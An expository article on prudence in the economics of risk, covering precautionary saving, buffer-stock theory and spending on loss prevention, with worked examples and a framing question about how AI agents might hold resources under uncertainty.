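# Prudence, Precautionary Resource Accumulation and Prevention Effort in AI Agents

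## What is prudence, and how does it differ from risk aversion?

In the economics of risk, a prudent agent prefers to face an unavoidable risk when it is well off rather than when it is badly off. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. The two preferences often occur together, but they are distinct and affect different decisions. Risk aversion helps explain why people buy insurance, while prudence helps explain why they save more when their future income becomes less certain. Prudence also affects how much people spend on preventing a loss, though less predictably.

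### Utility and risk aversion

The standard account of choice under risk starts from a utility function u(w), which assigns a number to each level of wealth w. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The agent need not feel anything or know that it has a utility function. The function summarizes the agent's choices, so economists can try the same mathematics on a person, a company or software.

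Marginal utility, u'(w), is the extra utility from one more unit of wealth. In most of the utility functions economists use, it falls as wealth rises. With u(w) = ln w, going from 50 to 51 adds about 0.020, and going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.010. An even chance of 100 or 50 averages 75, but an agent with this utility function loses more utility by falling 25 short of that average than it gains by exceeding it by 25. The agent values the gamble the same as a sure 70.7, its certainty equivalent, so it would prefer a sure 75. Falling marginal utility means a negative second derivative, u'' < 0, which under expected utility is equivalent to risk aversion.

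### Choosing where the risk goes

Now suppose the agent holds that gamble, 100 or 50 with equal chances, and must take on a further risk that adds or subtracts 30 with equal chances. It can only choose whether this risk comes with the 100 or with the 50. An agent that always attaches such a risk to the better outcome is prudent.

*Putting Risk in its Proper Place* (Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger, 2005; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006) defines prudence by this choice. The definition requires the same preference at every starting wealth, for every sure loss (here, the 50 that separates the two outcomes) and for every independent risk that averages zero. A single answer can therefore rule out prudence but cannot establish it.

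| Arrangement | Outcomes and probabilities | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attached to the 100 | 50 (1/2), 70 (1/4), 130 (1/4) | 75 | 1,075 | +0.96 |
| Risk attached to the 50 | 100 (1/2), 80 (1/4), 20 (1/4) | 75 | 1,075 | −0.96 |

The two arrangements are mirror images around 75, so they have the same mean and variance, and anyone who judges gambles only by those two measures has no reason to prefer either. They differ in skewness, the direction of the longer tail. With the risk on the 100, the upper tail reaches 130 and the worst outcome is 50, while with the risk on the 50, the lower tail reaches 20. *Consistency of Higher Order Risk Preferences* (Deck and Schlesinger, 2012) used pairs with equal mean and variance in the laboratory, so dislike of variance alone could not explain the subjects' answers.

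Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger describe prudence in a risk-averse agent as a preference for keeping two harms apart. The harms are ending up with the lower amount and bearing the extra risk. A prudent agent would rather be certain to suffer exactly one of them than face an even chance of suffering both or neither.

### The third derivative

The other definition of prudence is a positive third derivative, u''' > 0, and it takes only a few lines to see why it matches the choice. Call the extra risk ε and write E for an average over its outcomes. The utility lost by adding the risk at wealth w is

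θ(w) = u(w) − E[u(w + ε)].

Hammitt (2022), in *Downside Risk Aversion vs Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, calls this quantity the utility premium. Each branch of the gamble happens half the time, so attaching the risk to the 100 costs θ(100)/2 in expected utility and attaching it to the 50 costs θ(50)/2. The agent prefers the 100 exactly when θ(100) is the smaller number. It prefers the better outcome in every such choice when θ falls as wealth rises, and the slope of θ is

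θ'(w) = u'(w) − E[u'(w + ε)].

Marginal utility is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then levels off, exactly when u''' ≥ 0. A zero-mean risk then raises average marginal utility (by Jensen's inequality), and the slope is negative. Conversely, if u''' were negative over some range of wealth, a small enough loss and a small enough risk within that range would reverse the agent's choice. The strict and weak versions of the inequality differ only in how they treat indifference.

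For the logarithmic agent, θ(50) is 0.223 and θ(100) is 0.047, so the same plus-or-minus 30 risk reduces expected utility nearly five times as much at wealth 50 as at wealth 100. The risk also raises the agent's average marginal utility at wealth 100 from 0.0100 to 0.0110. This makes an extra unit of resources worth about 10% more to the agent, which is the basis for the saving result.

Hayne Leland and Agnar Sandmo had noticed the third derivative's role in saving by 1970. In 1980, Menezes, Geiss and Tressler connected it to a preference they named downside risk aversion, but economists long overlooked their paper, according to Crainich (2016) in *Les apports de la théorie du risque dans la compréhension des décisions*. Kimball (1990), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, introduced the name now used, prudence, and a measure of its strength. Absolute prudence is the ratio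 −u'''/u'', which has the same form as the usual measure of absolute risk aversion, −u''/u', with each derivative one order higher. The third derivative alone can't measure the strength of prudence, because multiplying a utility function by ten makes u''' ten times larger without changing any of the agent's choices.

The choice and the derivative are guaranteed to match only under expected utility. *Risk Apportionment* (Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger, 2017) gives an example where they don't. An agent has an even chance of receiving 2 or 3, and must add a risk to one of those outcomes. The risk loses 2 with probability 1/3 and gains 1 with probability 2/3. Both placements have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, so an expected-utility agent with u''' = 0 is indifferent. An agent that follows Yaari's dual theory values money linearly and is cautious because it gives bad outcomes more weight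 than their probabilities. This agent can strictly prefer to add the risk to the 2, even when the third derivative of its probability-weighting function is zero. The choice is probably the safer definition for an agent that may not follow expected utility, since an experimenter can offer it without knowing what the agent maximises.

### Four utility functions

Most of what follows uses four families of utility function. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), an agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change with its wealth. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), its attitude to a gamble over a given share of its wealth doesn't change with its wealth. The last two columns give the certainty equivalent of each arrangement of the 100/50 gamble, with b = 1/400, α = 0.02 and γ = 1.

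| Utility | u(w) | Absolute risk aversion | Absolute prudence | Risk on the 100 | Risk on the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Quadratic | w − bw², for w below 1/(2b) | 2b/(1 − 2bw) | 0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| CARA | 1 − exp(−αw) | α | α | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| CRRA | w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w if γ = 1 | γ/w | (γ + 1)/w | 69.1 | 63.2 |

The quadratic agent is the clearest case of risk aversion without prudence. It would give up 4.2 to swap either arrangement for a sure amount, but it is indifferent to where the plus-or-minus 30 goes.

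The CARA agent's preference is more puzzling, because it would pay the same 8.5 to remove the plus-or-minus 30 risk at a wealth of 50 or 100, yet it still prefers to bear the risk at 100. Hammitt resolves this by replacing the risky branch with its certainty equivalent. With the risk on the 50, the agent in effect faces 41.5 or 100, and with the risk on the 100, it faces 50 or 91.5. Both pairs average 70.7, but the second is narrower, so a risk-averse agent prefers it. We should therefore expect most risk-averse agents to prefer putting risk on the better outcome.

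It also follows that prudence does not require risk aversion to decline with wealth. Schneider and Sutter (2026) write in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that prudence implies decreasing risk aversion. If they mean absolute risk aversion, the CARA agent is a counterexample, and it is decreasing risk aversion that implies prudence. Hammitt uses the identity r' = r(r − p), where r is absolute risk aversion and p is absolute prudence, so a risk-averse agent's r falls with wealth only where p exceeds r. For CARA the two are equal. For CRRA, r = γ/w and r' = −γ/w², and solving the identity for p gives the (γ + 1)/w in the table.

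Risk aversion and prudence tend to occur together, and a theorem helps explain why. *Even imprudent risk lovers may engage in precautionary saving* (Sorge, 2024) recounts Menegatti's 2001 proof that if an agent always wants more wealth, is risk-averse at every level of wealth from zero upward, and has a utility function whose third derivative never changes sign, then that derivative is positive, which makes the agent prudent. Quadratic utility falls outside the theorem only because it stops rising. With b = 1/400, any wealth beyond 200 would make the agent worse off.

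### Prudent gamblers

Every prudent agent so far has also been risk-averse, but the choice doesn't require the agent to dislike the extra risk. *Even (Mixed) Risk Lovers Are Prudent* (Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Trannoy, 2013) showed that risk lovers, whose utility functions have a positive second derivative, can be prudent too. A risk-averse agent attaches the plus-or-minus 30 to the 100 because it sees the risk as a harm that the 100 can better absorb. A risk lover sees the risk as a good thing, and if it likes to combine good things with good things, it also attaches the risk to the 100.

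Take u(w) = w³. Its second derivative is 6w and its third is 6, both positive. This agent values the gamble at 88.7 with the risk on the 100 and at 85.7 with the risk on the 50, although either pays only 75 on average. It is prudent, and it would overpay for any fair gamble on offer. (Its ratio −u'''/u'' comes out negative, at −1/w, so absolute prudence is a sensible gauge of strength only for risk-averse agents.)

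The word "mixed" in that title restricts the result to risk lovers whose utility function has only positive derivatives. Ebert (2013), in a comment also titled *Even (Mixed) Risk Lovers Are Prudent*, pointed out that common risk-loving functions can lack this property. For example, u(w) = w^1.5 has a positive second derivative and a negative third, so an agent with this function is imprudent and attaches the risk to the 50. Sorge notes that, by another of Menegatti's results, a risk lover whose marginal utility is bounded must be imprudent. An agent can therefore be prudent without being risk averse, but many possible risk lovers are imprudent.

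Deck and Schlesinger had 57 undergraduates at the University of Arkansas choose between pairs of lotteries, and paid them in cash for one choice picked at random. Most were risk-averse and most were prudent. The correlation between a student's share of risk-loving choices and share of imprudent choices was close to zero (−0.006). Risk lovers' answers on the prudence tasks did not differ significantly from everyone else's (p = 0.394). This isn't strong evidence that there is no difference, because the sample was small and risk lovers were a minority of it, but it is what the theory of mixed risk lovers would predict.

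The word "prudent" is slightly misleading, because in ordinary speech a prudent person is careful, avoids gambles and takes precautions. In the economists' sense, the w³ agent is prudent even though it likes gambles, while the quadratic agent turns down every fair bet and has zero prudence. Prudence in this sense can even reduce an agent's effort to prevent a loss, depending on when it makes that effort and how likely the loss is.

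### Precautions, background risk and AI agents

The theory treats two kinds of precaution differently. Self-protection, or prevention, is spending that lowers the probability of a loss without changing its size, while self-insurance, or mitigation, is spending that lowers the size without changing the probability. Quiroga and Tanner (2024) make this distinction in *Revealing risk preferences*, a field study of earthquake survivors in Turkey, and credit it to Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972). In software, testing a program before release is self-protection against a fault, and keeping a backup is self-insurance.

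A background risk is one that the agent cannot avoid and that is independent of the choice under study. Crainich describes it as a risk that people can neither insure nor modify. For example, a shopkeeper deciding whether to buy a burglar alarm may also face uncertain sales next year, which the alarm does not affect.

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with limited human direction. It may not know how much it will later need of resources such as cash, computing time or a quota of calls to an outside service. Two questions from economics apply to such an agent. Does it gather or hold on to more resources when its future becomes more uncertain? And when will it give some of them up to make a loss less likely or less severe? If the agent's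 utility function is known, theorems largely answer both questions. A language model has no utility function that we can look up, so for agents built on one, the theorems give predictions that experiments still have to test.

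## Why does a prudent agent save more when its future is uncertain?

Saving moves resources from today to tomorrow, and risk makes an extra unit tomorrow worth more to a prudent agent (about 10% more in the logarithmic example). Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, worked out the effect on saving in a two-period model. Sandmo (1970) published a closely related analysis.

### The two-period model

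Suppose an agent receives income y today and expects y again tomorrow. It cares equally about the two periods, and savings earn no interest. If it saves s, it consumes y − s today and y + s tomorrow. Consumption here means any final use of the resource, so the model applies to computing time as well as a salary. When income is certain and marginal utility falls, the agent does best by consuming the same amount in both periods, so it saves nothing.

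Now add a zero-mean risk ε to tomorrow's income. The agent chooses s to maximise

u(y − s) + E[u(y + s + ε)],

and the best choice satisfies

u'(y − s) = E[u'(y + s + ε)].

The left side is the utility the agent gives up today by saving one more unit, and the right side is the utility it expects that unit to add tomorrow. At s = 0, the left side is u'(y). A prudent agent's marginal utility is convex, so the risk makes the right side larger than u'(y), and the agent gains by saving. Each unit saved raises marginal utility today and lowers expected marginal utility tomorrow, so the agent stops at the positive s where the two are equal.

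For a prudent agent (u''' > 0), risk to tomorrow's income raises expected marginal utility tomorrow above marginal utility today. Because the agent is also risk-averse (u'' < 0), saving more narrows this gap until the two are equal. A risk-averse agent with u''' < 0 would respond to the same risk by saving less. The logarithmic agent, with an income of 100 in each period and a risk of plus or minus 30 tomorrow, saves 4.3.

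The result also holds when an existing risk increases. *A Characterization of the n-th Degree Bounded Stochastic Dominance* (2022) states a general version, credited to Sandmo. At any fixed rate of return, a prudent agent saves more when tomorrow's income becomes riskier, for example when its possible values spread out around the same average.

Prudence guarantees extra saving only when the risk falls on income. If the risk falls on the savings themselves, saving more also puts more at stake. Suppose a CRRA agent with relative risk aversion γ saves s today and will live tomorrow entirely on Rs, where R is uncertain. The last unit saved is worth E[R·u'(Rs)], which is proportional to E[R^(1−γ)]. A wider spread in R around the same mean raises this quantity if γ is above 1, lowers it if γ is below 1, and has no effect if γ = 1. The agent is prudent in all three cases, so even a prudent agent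 could reasonably store fewer credits if they might lose their value.

### The precautionary premium

Kimball measured the strength of the saving motive by converting the risk into a sure loss. The precautionary premium ψ is the sure loss that would raise marginal utility as much as the risk does:

u'(w − ψ) = E[u'(w + ε)].

Substituting this into the saving condition, with tomorrow's wealth w = y + s, gives y − s = y + s − ψ, so s = ψ/2. The agent saves as if it were certain to lose ψ tomorrow, and it spreads that loss evenly over the two periods.

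For small risks there is a simple approximation. The left side of the definition is roughly u'(w) − ψu''(w), and the right side is roughly u'(w) + ½σ²u'''(w), where σ² is the variance of the risk. Equating them gives

ψ ≈ ½σ² × (−u'''/u''),

which is half the variance times absolute prudence.

The extra saving can be calculated exactly for CARA utility with risk aversion α. A risk of plus or minus k dollars multiplies the agent's average marginal utility by cosh(αk), the average of exp(αk) and exp(−αk). A sure loss of ψ multiplies it by exp(αψ). Setting these equal gives ψ = ln(cosh(αk))/α, which doesn't depend on wealth. If α = 0.01 per dollar and the risk is plus or minus $100, ψ is ln(cosh(1))/0.01, or about $43, so the agent saves about $22 more than it would with a certain income.

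| Risk to tomorrow's income | Premium ψ | Half the variance × α | Extra saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±$10 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| ±$100 | $43.38 | $50 | $21.69 |
| ±$1,000 | $930.69 | $5,000 | $465.34 |
| Normal, standard deviation $100 | $50 | $50 | $25 |
| Normal, standard deviation $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

The approximation is excellent for the $10 risk, about 15% too high for the $100 risk and useless for the $1,000 risk, where it gives a premium five times the worst loss. The true premium ψ can't exceed the worst loss L, because the agent's marginal utility tomorrow is never above u'(w − L), so its average can't be either. For large plus-or-minus risks, the CARA premium is about $69 less than the worst loss, so each extra dollar of risk adds almost a dollar to the premium and 50 cents to saving.

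A normally distributed risk has no largest possible loss. Its premium under CARA is exactly ασ²/2, so it quadruples each time the standard deviation doubles and has no upper limit. The risks in the two $1,000 rows have the same mean and variance, yet the agent saves over five times as much against the normal risk. The agent's beliefs about rare, extreme losses can therefore affect its saving more than the variance does.

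The $2,500 in the last row could easily be more than the agent's income today. The formula would then give negative consumption, which CARA utility permits but most real situations don't. *Exponential utility with non-negative consumption* (2011) rules out negative consumption and proves that the agent still has a precautionary motive in a market where it can't hedge all of its risks.

Quadratic utility is the opposite extreme. Its marginal utility is a straight line, so average marginal utility over a zero-mean risk equals u'(w). The precautionary premium and the extra saving are therefore both zero, however large the risk. The agent would still pay to remove the risk, but the risk gives it no reason to save more.

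For the CARA agent, the precautionary premium equals the amount it would pay to remove the risk, $43.38 in the $100 case, because its utility and marginal utility have the same exponential shape. The logarithmic agent would pay 4.6 to remove the plus-or-minus 30 risk at a wealth of 100, but its precautionary premium is 9.0. According to *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, decreasing absolute risk aversion is enough to make an agent's precautionary saving motive stronger than its risk aversion. This holds even when preferences separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, which ordinary expected utility combines in a single function.

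### Why the saving can stop

Over many periods, a motive to save need not make the reserve grow forever, partly because the premium shrinks with wealth for many utility functions. The logarithmic agent's premium for a plus-or-minus 30 risk is 900/w, which is 18 at a wealth of 50, 9 at 100 and 0.9 at 1,000. But even a small premium gives the agent some reason to save, so something else must offset it for the reserve to stop growing.

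In *The Buffer-Stock Theory of Saving* (Carroll, 1992), impatience counteracts the precautionary motive to save. An agent is impatient in this sense if it would want to spend more than its income when its future was certain. Such an agent has a target level of wealth. It saves when its reserve is below the target, because its fear of a bad shock outweighs its impatience, and spends the excess when its reserve is above the target, because its impatience is then stronger.

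A small example shows the balance. A logarithmic agent earns no interest and values next year's utility at 96% of this year's. It is content with its current spending c if

1/c = 0.96 × E[1/c'],

where c' is next year's consumption. This holds exactly when c' is equally likely to be 20% above or 20% below c, since the average of 1/0.8 and 1/1.2 is 1/0.96. With a thinner reserve, the same shock to income might move consumption by 30% in either direction. The right side would then be about 5% larger than the left, and the agent would cut its spending. With a thicker reserve the swing might be only 10%, the right side would be about 3% smaller, and the agent would spend more.

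Carroll used 12,380 yearly observations of American households to estimate the risks they face. In 81 of these observations, income from sources other than capital fell below a tenth of the household's average. Rare events like these have a large effect in the model. When consumers start to think unemployment is more likely, their target rises and they save until they reach it, even if they expect the same average income as before.

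Carroll (2001), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, calculated how large the reserve would be. The simulated households had a relative risk aversion of 2, discounted the future at about 4% a year, earned 4% interest and had a 0.5% chance each year of receiving no income. Households that expected their income to grow by 3% a year held an average of 0.43 years of income, or about five months. The average was 0.52 years of income with 2% growth and 2.26 years with no growth.

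These figures depend on income growth because discounting and interest nearly cancel, so most of the households' impatience comes from expecting to be richer later. Households count as impatient if (Rβ)^(1/γ) < G, where R is the return on savings, β the weight on next year's utility, γ relative risk aversion and G the growth factor of income. With no growth, the left side is 0.9992 and the right side is 1, so the households only just qualify. Their target reserve is still finite, but it is five times as large as it is with growth.

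The target also affects what an agent does with a windfall. Carroll's households with 3% growth spend about a third of an unexpected gain within the year, compared with about 4% if their future income were certain. An extra dollar makes them safer, which weakens their reason to hold back. (Limits on borrowing can produce much the same behaviour.)

Carroll and Shanker (2025) proved in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* that the target exists for CRRA agents if a stricter form of the impatience condition and two technical conditions hold. The agent's resources are expected to rise when they are below the target and fall when they are above it. The target is a ratio of resources to permanent income, which is roughly the income the agent would receive without temporary shocks. An agent whose income keeps growing will therefore keep adding to its reserve in absolute terms.

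The stricter condition can fail. When Carroll and Shanker quadrupled the variance of permanent income shocks in their standard example, the individual target disappeared. This happens because bad permanent shocks shrink the agent's income, which raises the ratio of resources to income even when the agent hasn't saved any more. Greater caution doesn't explain the result, because precautionary saving against income risk becomes negligible at very high wealth.

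All of this assumes that the agent knows the odds. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that don't know how long good or bad conditions tend to last and must learn it from experience. In their simulations, agents that at first give some weight to less persistent conditions see more risk ahead and build larger reserves. The motive to save more weakens as they learn, but the extra wealth persists. An observer who later judged such an agent only by its reserve would overestimate how much risk it currently sees.

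An agent that is not impatient enough may never stop adding to its savings. These models also assume that income arrives whatever the agent does, but an AI agent might be able to work for more resources. This difference matters for whether prudence would strengthen its drive to acquire them.

### When the agent can trade the risk away

The two-period agent can respond to risk only by consuming less today. *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* (Ventura and Horioka, 2025) adds a second asset and shows that prudence is then neither necessary nor sufficient for saving to rise with risk. The asset pays one unit in one of tomorrow's two equally likely states and nothing in the other. A risk-neutral trader will buy or sell it for 0.5, its average payoff.

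The quadratic agent has zero prudence, but risk can still raise its riskless savings. Suppose its income is 4 today and either 5 or 3 tomorrow. It sells two claims on the good state for a total of 1 today and stores the proceeds. Tomorrow it has 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 in the good state and 3 + 1 = 4 in the bad one. The risk has raised its riskless savings from 0 to 1.

Their example of an agent with logarithmic utility shows that prudence isn't sufficient for risk to increase saving. The agent has 10 today and will receive either 2 or 6 tomorrow. If it were certain to receive 4 tomorrow, it would save 3. With the risk, it spends 2 on four claims that each pay 1 in the bad state and puts only 1 into riskless savings, so it can consume 7 today and 7 tomorrow in either state. Without the claims, the same risk would raise its saving from 3 to about 3.27, as the standard theory predicts.

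Ventura and Horioka's algebra is right, but their conclusion depends on counting only the riskless asset as saving. Consumption today is 4 in one example and 7 in the other, with or without the risk. *Exponential utility with non-negative consumption* takes saving to mean less consumption, and on that definition neither agent's saving has changed. This is expected, because both agents have fully insured themselves and no risk remains to save against. The theorem assumes that the agent can't trade its risk away, and Ventura and Horioka change that assumption. Their examples are better as a warning about measurement than as an objection to the theorem, since an agent's cash balance can rise or fall with risk for reasons unrelated to prudence.

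### When the risk is only a possible loss

Ventura and Horioka's other exception applies when the risk doesn't average zero. Unemployment and illness can reduce income but rarely raise it, so they lower average income as well as making it uncertain. Any risk-averse agent will save in response, even if it isn't prudent, because its marginal utility falls with wealth and a possible loss with no offsetting gain therefore raises its average marginal utility.

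In one example, an agent with the quadratic utility function 100x − x² earns 20 today and 20 tomorrow, but has a 50% chance of losing some fraction of tomorrow's income. It saves 5 times that fraction, so it saves 2.5 if it might lose half and 5 if it might lose all of it.

This saving does not depend on uncertainty, though. A one-half chance of losing 10 lowers the agent's average income tomorrow to 15. If the agent knew for certain that it would receive 15, it would also save 2.5, to even out its consumption at 17.5. Ventura and Horioka call this response "intertemporal precautionary saving" and describe it as a weaker form of the usual kind. The quadratic agent does no precautionary saving under the narrower definition, which counts only the saving that exists because the future is uncertain.

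Ventura and Horioka use an approximation to show that an agent's saving responds more strongly to the size of such a loss when its absolute prudence is higher. An agent with logarithmic utility facing the same one-half chance of losing 10 saves about 3.19. It would save 2.5 if its income tomorrow were certain to be 15, so only the remaining 0.69 is precautionary.

A test of prudence in an AI agent has to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a lower expected budget. If an experimenter warns an agent that it may lose half of its budget, the agent could hold more back only because its expected budget is lower. The experimenter would also need to measure how much the agent holds back when it is certain to have that lower budget.

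## Does prudence raise or lower spending on prevention?

Besides saving against a possible loss, an agent can spend money to make the loss less likely. Prudent agents often spend less on this than other agents do, though we might expect them to spend more. Whether they spend more or less depends mainly on how likely the loss is and on whether they pay for prevention out of the same wealth that the loss would reduce.

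### Why risk aversion doesn't settle the question

In Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 model of self-protection, an agent with wealth w loses L with probability p(e), where e is its spending on prevention and p falls as e rises. The agent pays e whether or not the loss happens, so it ends up with either w − e or w − e − L. Prevention therefore makes the worst outcome less likely but also worse. Self-insurance, which reduces the size of the loss, doesn't have this drawback as long as it reduces the loss by more than it costs.

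Suppose an agent has 200 units and a 50% chance of losing 100. It can spend 10 on either a backup that cuts the loss to 80 or testing that cuts the probability of the loss to 40%.

| Precaution | Outcomes and probabilities | Mean | Variance | Certainty equivalent, logarithmic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (50%), 200 (50%) | 150 | 2,500 | 141.4 |
| Backup (self-insurance) | 110 (50%), 190 (50%) | 150 | 1,600 | 144.6 |
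| Testing (self-protection) | 90 (40%), 190 (60%) | 150 | 2,400 | 140.9 |

Both precautions use exactly as many resources as they save on average, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the three options in the table. Every risk-averse agent prefers the backup to no precaution, because the backup moves both outcomes towards the mean. But the agent with logarithmic utility prefers no precaution to testing, even though testing lowers the variance.

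Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that greater risk aversion always increases self-insurance but doesn't always increase self-protection. Self-insurance moves wealth from the good outcome to the bad one, where a more risk-averse agent values wealth relatively more, so that agent buys more self-insurance. Self-protection takes wealth from both outcomes, including the bad one, where the agent has the least wealth.

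(The result for self-insurance assumes that it works. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich describe a 1991 paper by Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg in which it might fail. An agent whose backup fails would end up with 90 instead of 100, so a more risk-averse agent might buy less of it.)

The probability of loss matters because it determines how often the agent bears the expense of prevention when it is already poor. With 200 and a possible loss of 100, the logarithmic agent would spend up to 13.4 to cut the probability from 10% to zero, but only up to 7.0 to cut it from 100% to 90%. A risk-neutral agent would spend up to 10 on either. In the second case, the agent still suffers the loss nine times out of ten, and its spending makes a certain outcome uncertain.

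Under expected utility, agents cannot be ranked in general by their willingness to spend on prevention. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, describes a 1992 theorem by Sweeney and Beard, which shows that for any two agents there is one prevention technology on which the first spends more and another on which the second spends more. Predicting which agent will spend more therefore requires an assumption about the technology, usually about the probability of loss that remains after a risk-neutral agent has spent its optimal amount.

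### Paying out of the wealth at risk

In the one-period model, the agent chooses e to maximise

p(e)u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e))u(w − e).

It gains from spending a little more if

−p'(e)[u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] > p(e)u'(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e))u'(w − e).

The left side is the benefit of the extra spending, which is the fall in probability multiplied by the utility at stake. The right side is the expected utility lost to that spending. For a risk-neutral agent, the condition simplifies to −p'(e)L > 1, so the agent stops spending when −p'(e) = 1/L.

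Now start a prudent agent at that level of spending and see whether it would want to spend more. Let wₙ be its wealth there if no loss occurs, and pₙ the probability of loss. Substituting 1/L for −p'(e), it spends more than the risk-neutral agent if

[u(wₙ) − u(wₙ − L)]/L > pₙu'(wₙ − L) + (1 − pₙ)u'(wₙ).

The left side is the average marginal utility over the interval from wₙ − L to wₙ. The right side is a weighted average of marginal utility at the two ends, with equal weights if pₙ = 1/2.

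The main result of *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention* (Eeckhoudt and Gollier, 2005), which describes prudence and prevention as "opponents rather than allies", is that a prudent agent spends less on prevention than a risk-neutral one. An imprudent agent spends more, and an agent with quadratic utility spends the same. A prudent agent's marginal utility is convex, so it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, and its average over the interval is below the average of those endpoints. The benefit of prevention is therefore smaller than the cost.

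For a CARA agent with αL = 1, such as α = 0.01 per dollar and a loss of $100, dividing both sides by u'(wₙ) gives a benefit of exp(1) − 1 = 1.718 and a cost of (1 + exp(1))/2 = 1.859. The agent would therefore spend less than the risk-neutral level.

The argument depends on the shape of marginal utility and does not require risk aversion. In an example from Peter's survey, an agent with 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35%. Paying leaves the mean at 135 and the variance at 2,275 but changes the skewness from +0.63 to −0.63. Every prudent agent refuses, even if it is risk-loving. Paying would lower the certainty equivalent from 127.5 to 124.6 for an agent with logarithmic utility, and from 151.1 to 149.1 for a risk-loving agent with utility w³.

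One assumption is that expected utility has a single peak as spending rises. Otherwise, knowing whether spending slightly more or slightly less than the risk-neutral level raises expected utility wouldn't tell us whether the best level is higher or lower. Peter (2025) points out in *The Self-Protection Problem* that expected utility need not be concave in spending, even with only one possible loss. For CARA agents, a convex logarithm of p(e) is enough to guarantee a single peak. This includes the case where each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability of loss by the same percentage.

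### How unlikely must the loss be?

When pₙ is below one half, the agent is less likely to pay for prevention in the bad outcome, so the expected cost falls. The benefit at a given wₙ and L is unchanged. For the quadratic agent, the benefit exceeds the cost whenever pₙ is below one half. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, trace this example to Dionne and Eeckhoudt. The result holds because the variance of the loss is p(1 − p)L², so lowering p reduces the variance when p is below one half and increases it when p is above one half.

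Prudence moves the threshold down. For a CARA agent, write x for αL. The benefit is (exp(x) − 1)/x and the cost is 1 + pₙ(exp(x) − 1), so the agent spends more than a risk-neutral one only if

pₙ < 1/x − 1/(exp(x) − 1).

The middle column below gives this threshold, calculated for several example values of αL. The last column gives the value from a simpler test.

| αL | Exact one-period threshold for pₙ | Threshold from the simpler test |
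|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With αL = 10, a dollar is worth about 22,000 times as much to the agent after the loss as without it. The agent therefore strongly prefers to avoid the loss, but also to avoid having even slightly less money if the loss occurs. Even a 15% chance of having to pay for prevention in that state is enough to make it spend less than a risk-neutral agent.

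The simpler test comes from Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*. They proved that a risk-averse agent whose absolute prudence falls with wealth spends more than a risk-neutral one if pₙ is below one half and

absolute prudence at wₙ − L ≤ (1 − 2pₙ)/(pₙL).

The right side doesn't depend on the agent's utility function. It equals the rate at which the variance of the loss changes with its probability, (1 − 2pₙ)L², divided by the third moment of the loss, pₙL³. When pₙ is below one half, more prevention reduces variance, which helps a risk-averse agent, but it also skews the loss distribution more towards rare, bad outcomes, which a prudent agent dislikes. The test is whether the first effect is large enough.

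For CARA utility, which has constant absolute prudence, the test becomes pₙ ≤ 1/(2 + αL). Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for an agent to spend more than a risk-neutral one. For example, an agent with αL = 1 and pₙ = 0.40 fails the test but still spends more. For the logarithmic agent with wₙ = 200 and a possible loss of 100, the test gives a threshold of 0.25, while the exact threshold is 0.39.

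Li and Dionne point out that very few risks have a probability above one half. This suggests that prudent agents will often spend more on prevention, at least when the loss is small relative to what they can bear. For very damaging losses, the probability must be far below one half for prudence to raise spending.

The thresholds are also hard to apply. They refer to the probability of loss that would remain after a risk-neutral agent chose its prevention effort, and an observer must know how well prevention works to calculate it. The probability also depends on the length of the period. Peter's survey estimates the risk of burglary for an American home at just under 1% a year, but at almost 14% over the 15-year life of an alarm, if the years are independent. The same alarm could therefore fall on different sides of a threshold depending on the period the agent considers.

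### Paying before the loss

Agents often pay for prevention well before the loss would occur. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, found that this can reverse Eeckhoudt and Gollier's result. The agent has w₁ today and w₂ tomorrow, pays e today, and may lose L tomorrow. It maximises

u(w₁ − e) + p(e)u(w₂ − L) + (1 − p(e))u(w₂).

At the risk-neutral level of spending, the benefit of spending a little more is again the average marginal utility over an interval, now from w₂ − L to w₂. But what the agent gives up is u'(w₁ − e), its marginal utility today.

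Menegatti assumed that the agent's wealth today, after paying the risk-neutral amount, equals its expected wealth tomorrow (w₁ − e = w₂ − pₙL). This removes the difference in wealth between periods as a reason to change spending. If pₙ = 1/2, the cost is marginal utility at the midpoint between w₂ − L and w₂, and the benefit is average marginal utility over that interval. A prudent agent's marginal utility is convex, so its average over the interval is above its value at the midpoint. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost, and the prudent agent spends more than a risk-neutral one.

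For the CARA agent with αL = 1, the benefit is still 1.718, but the cost falls from 1.859 to exp(0.5) = 1.649. With the same loss and the same probability, this agent would spend less than a risk-neutral agent in the one-period model and more in the two-period model.

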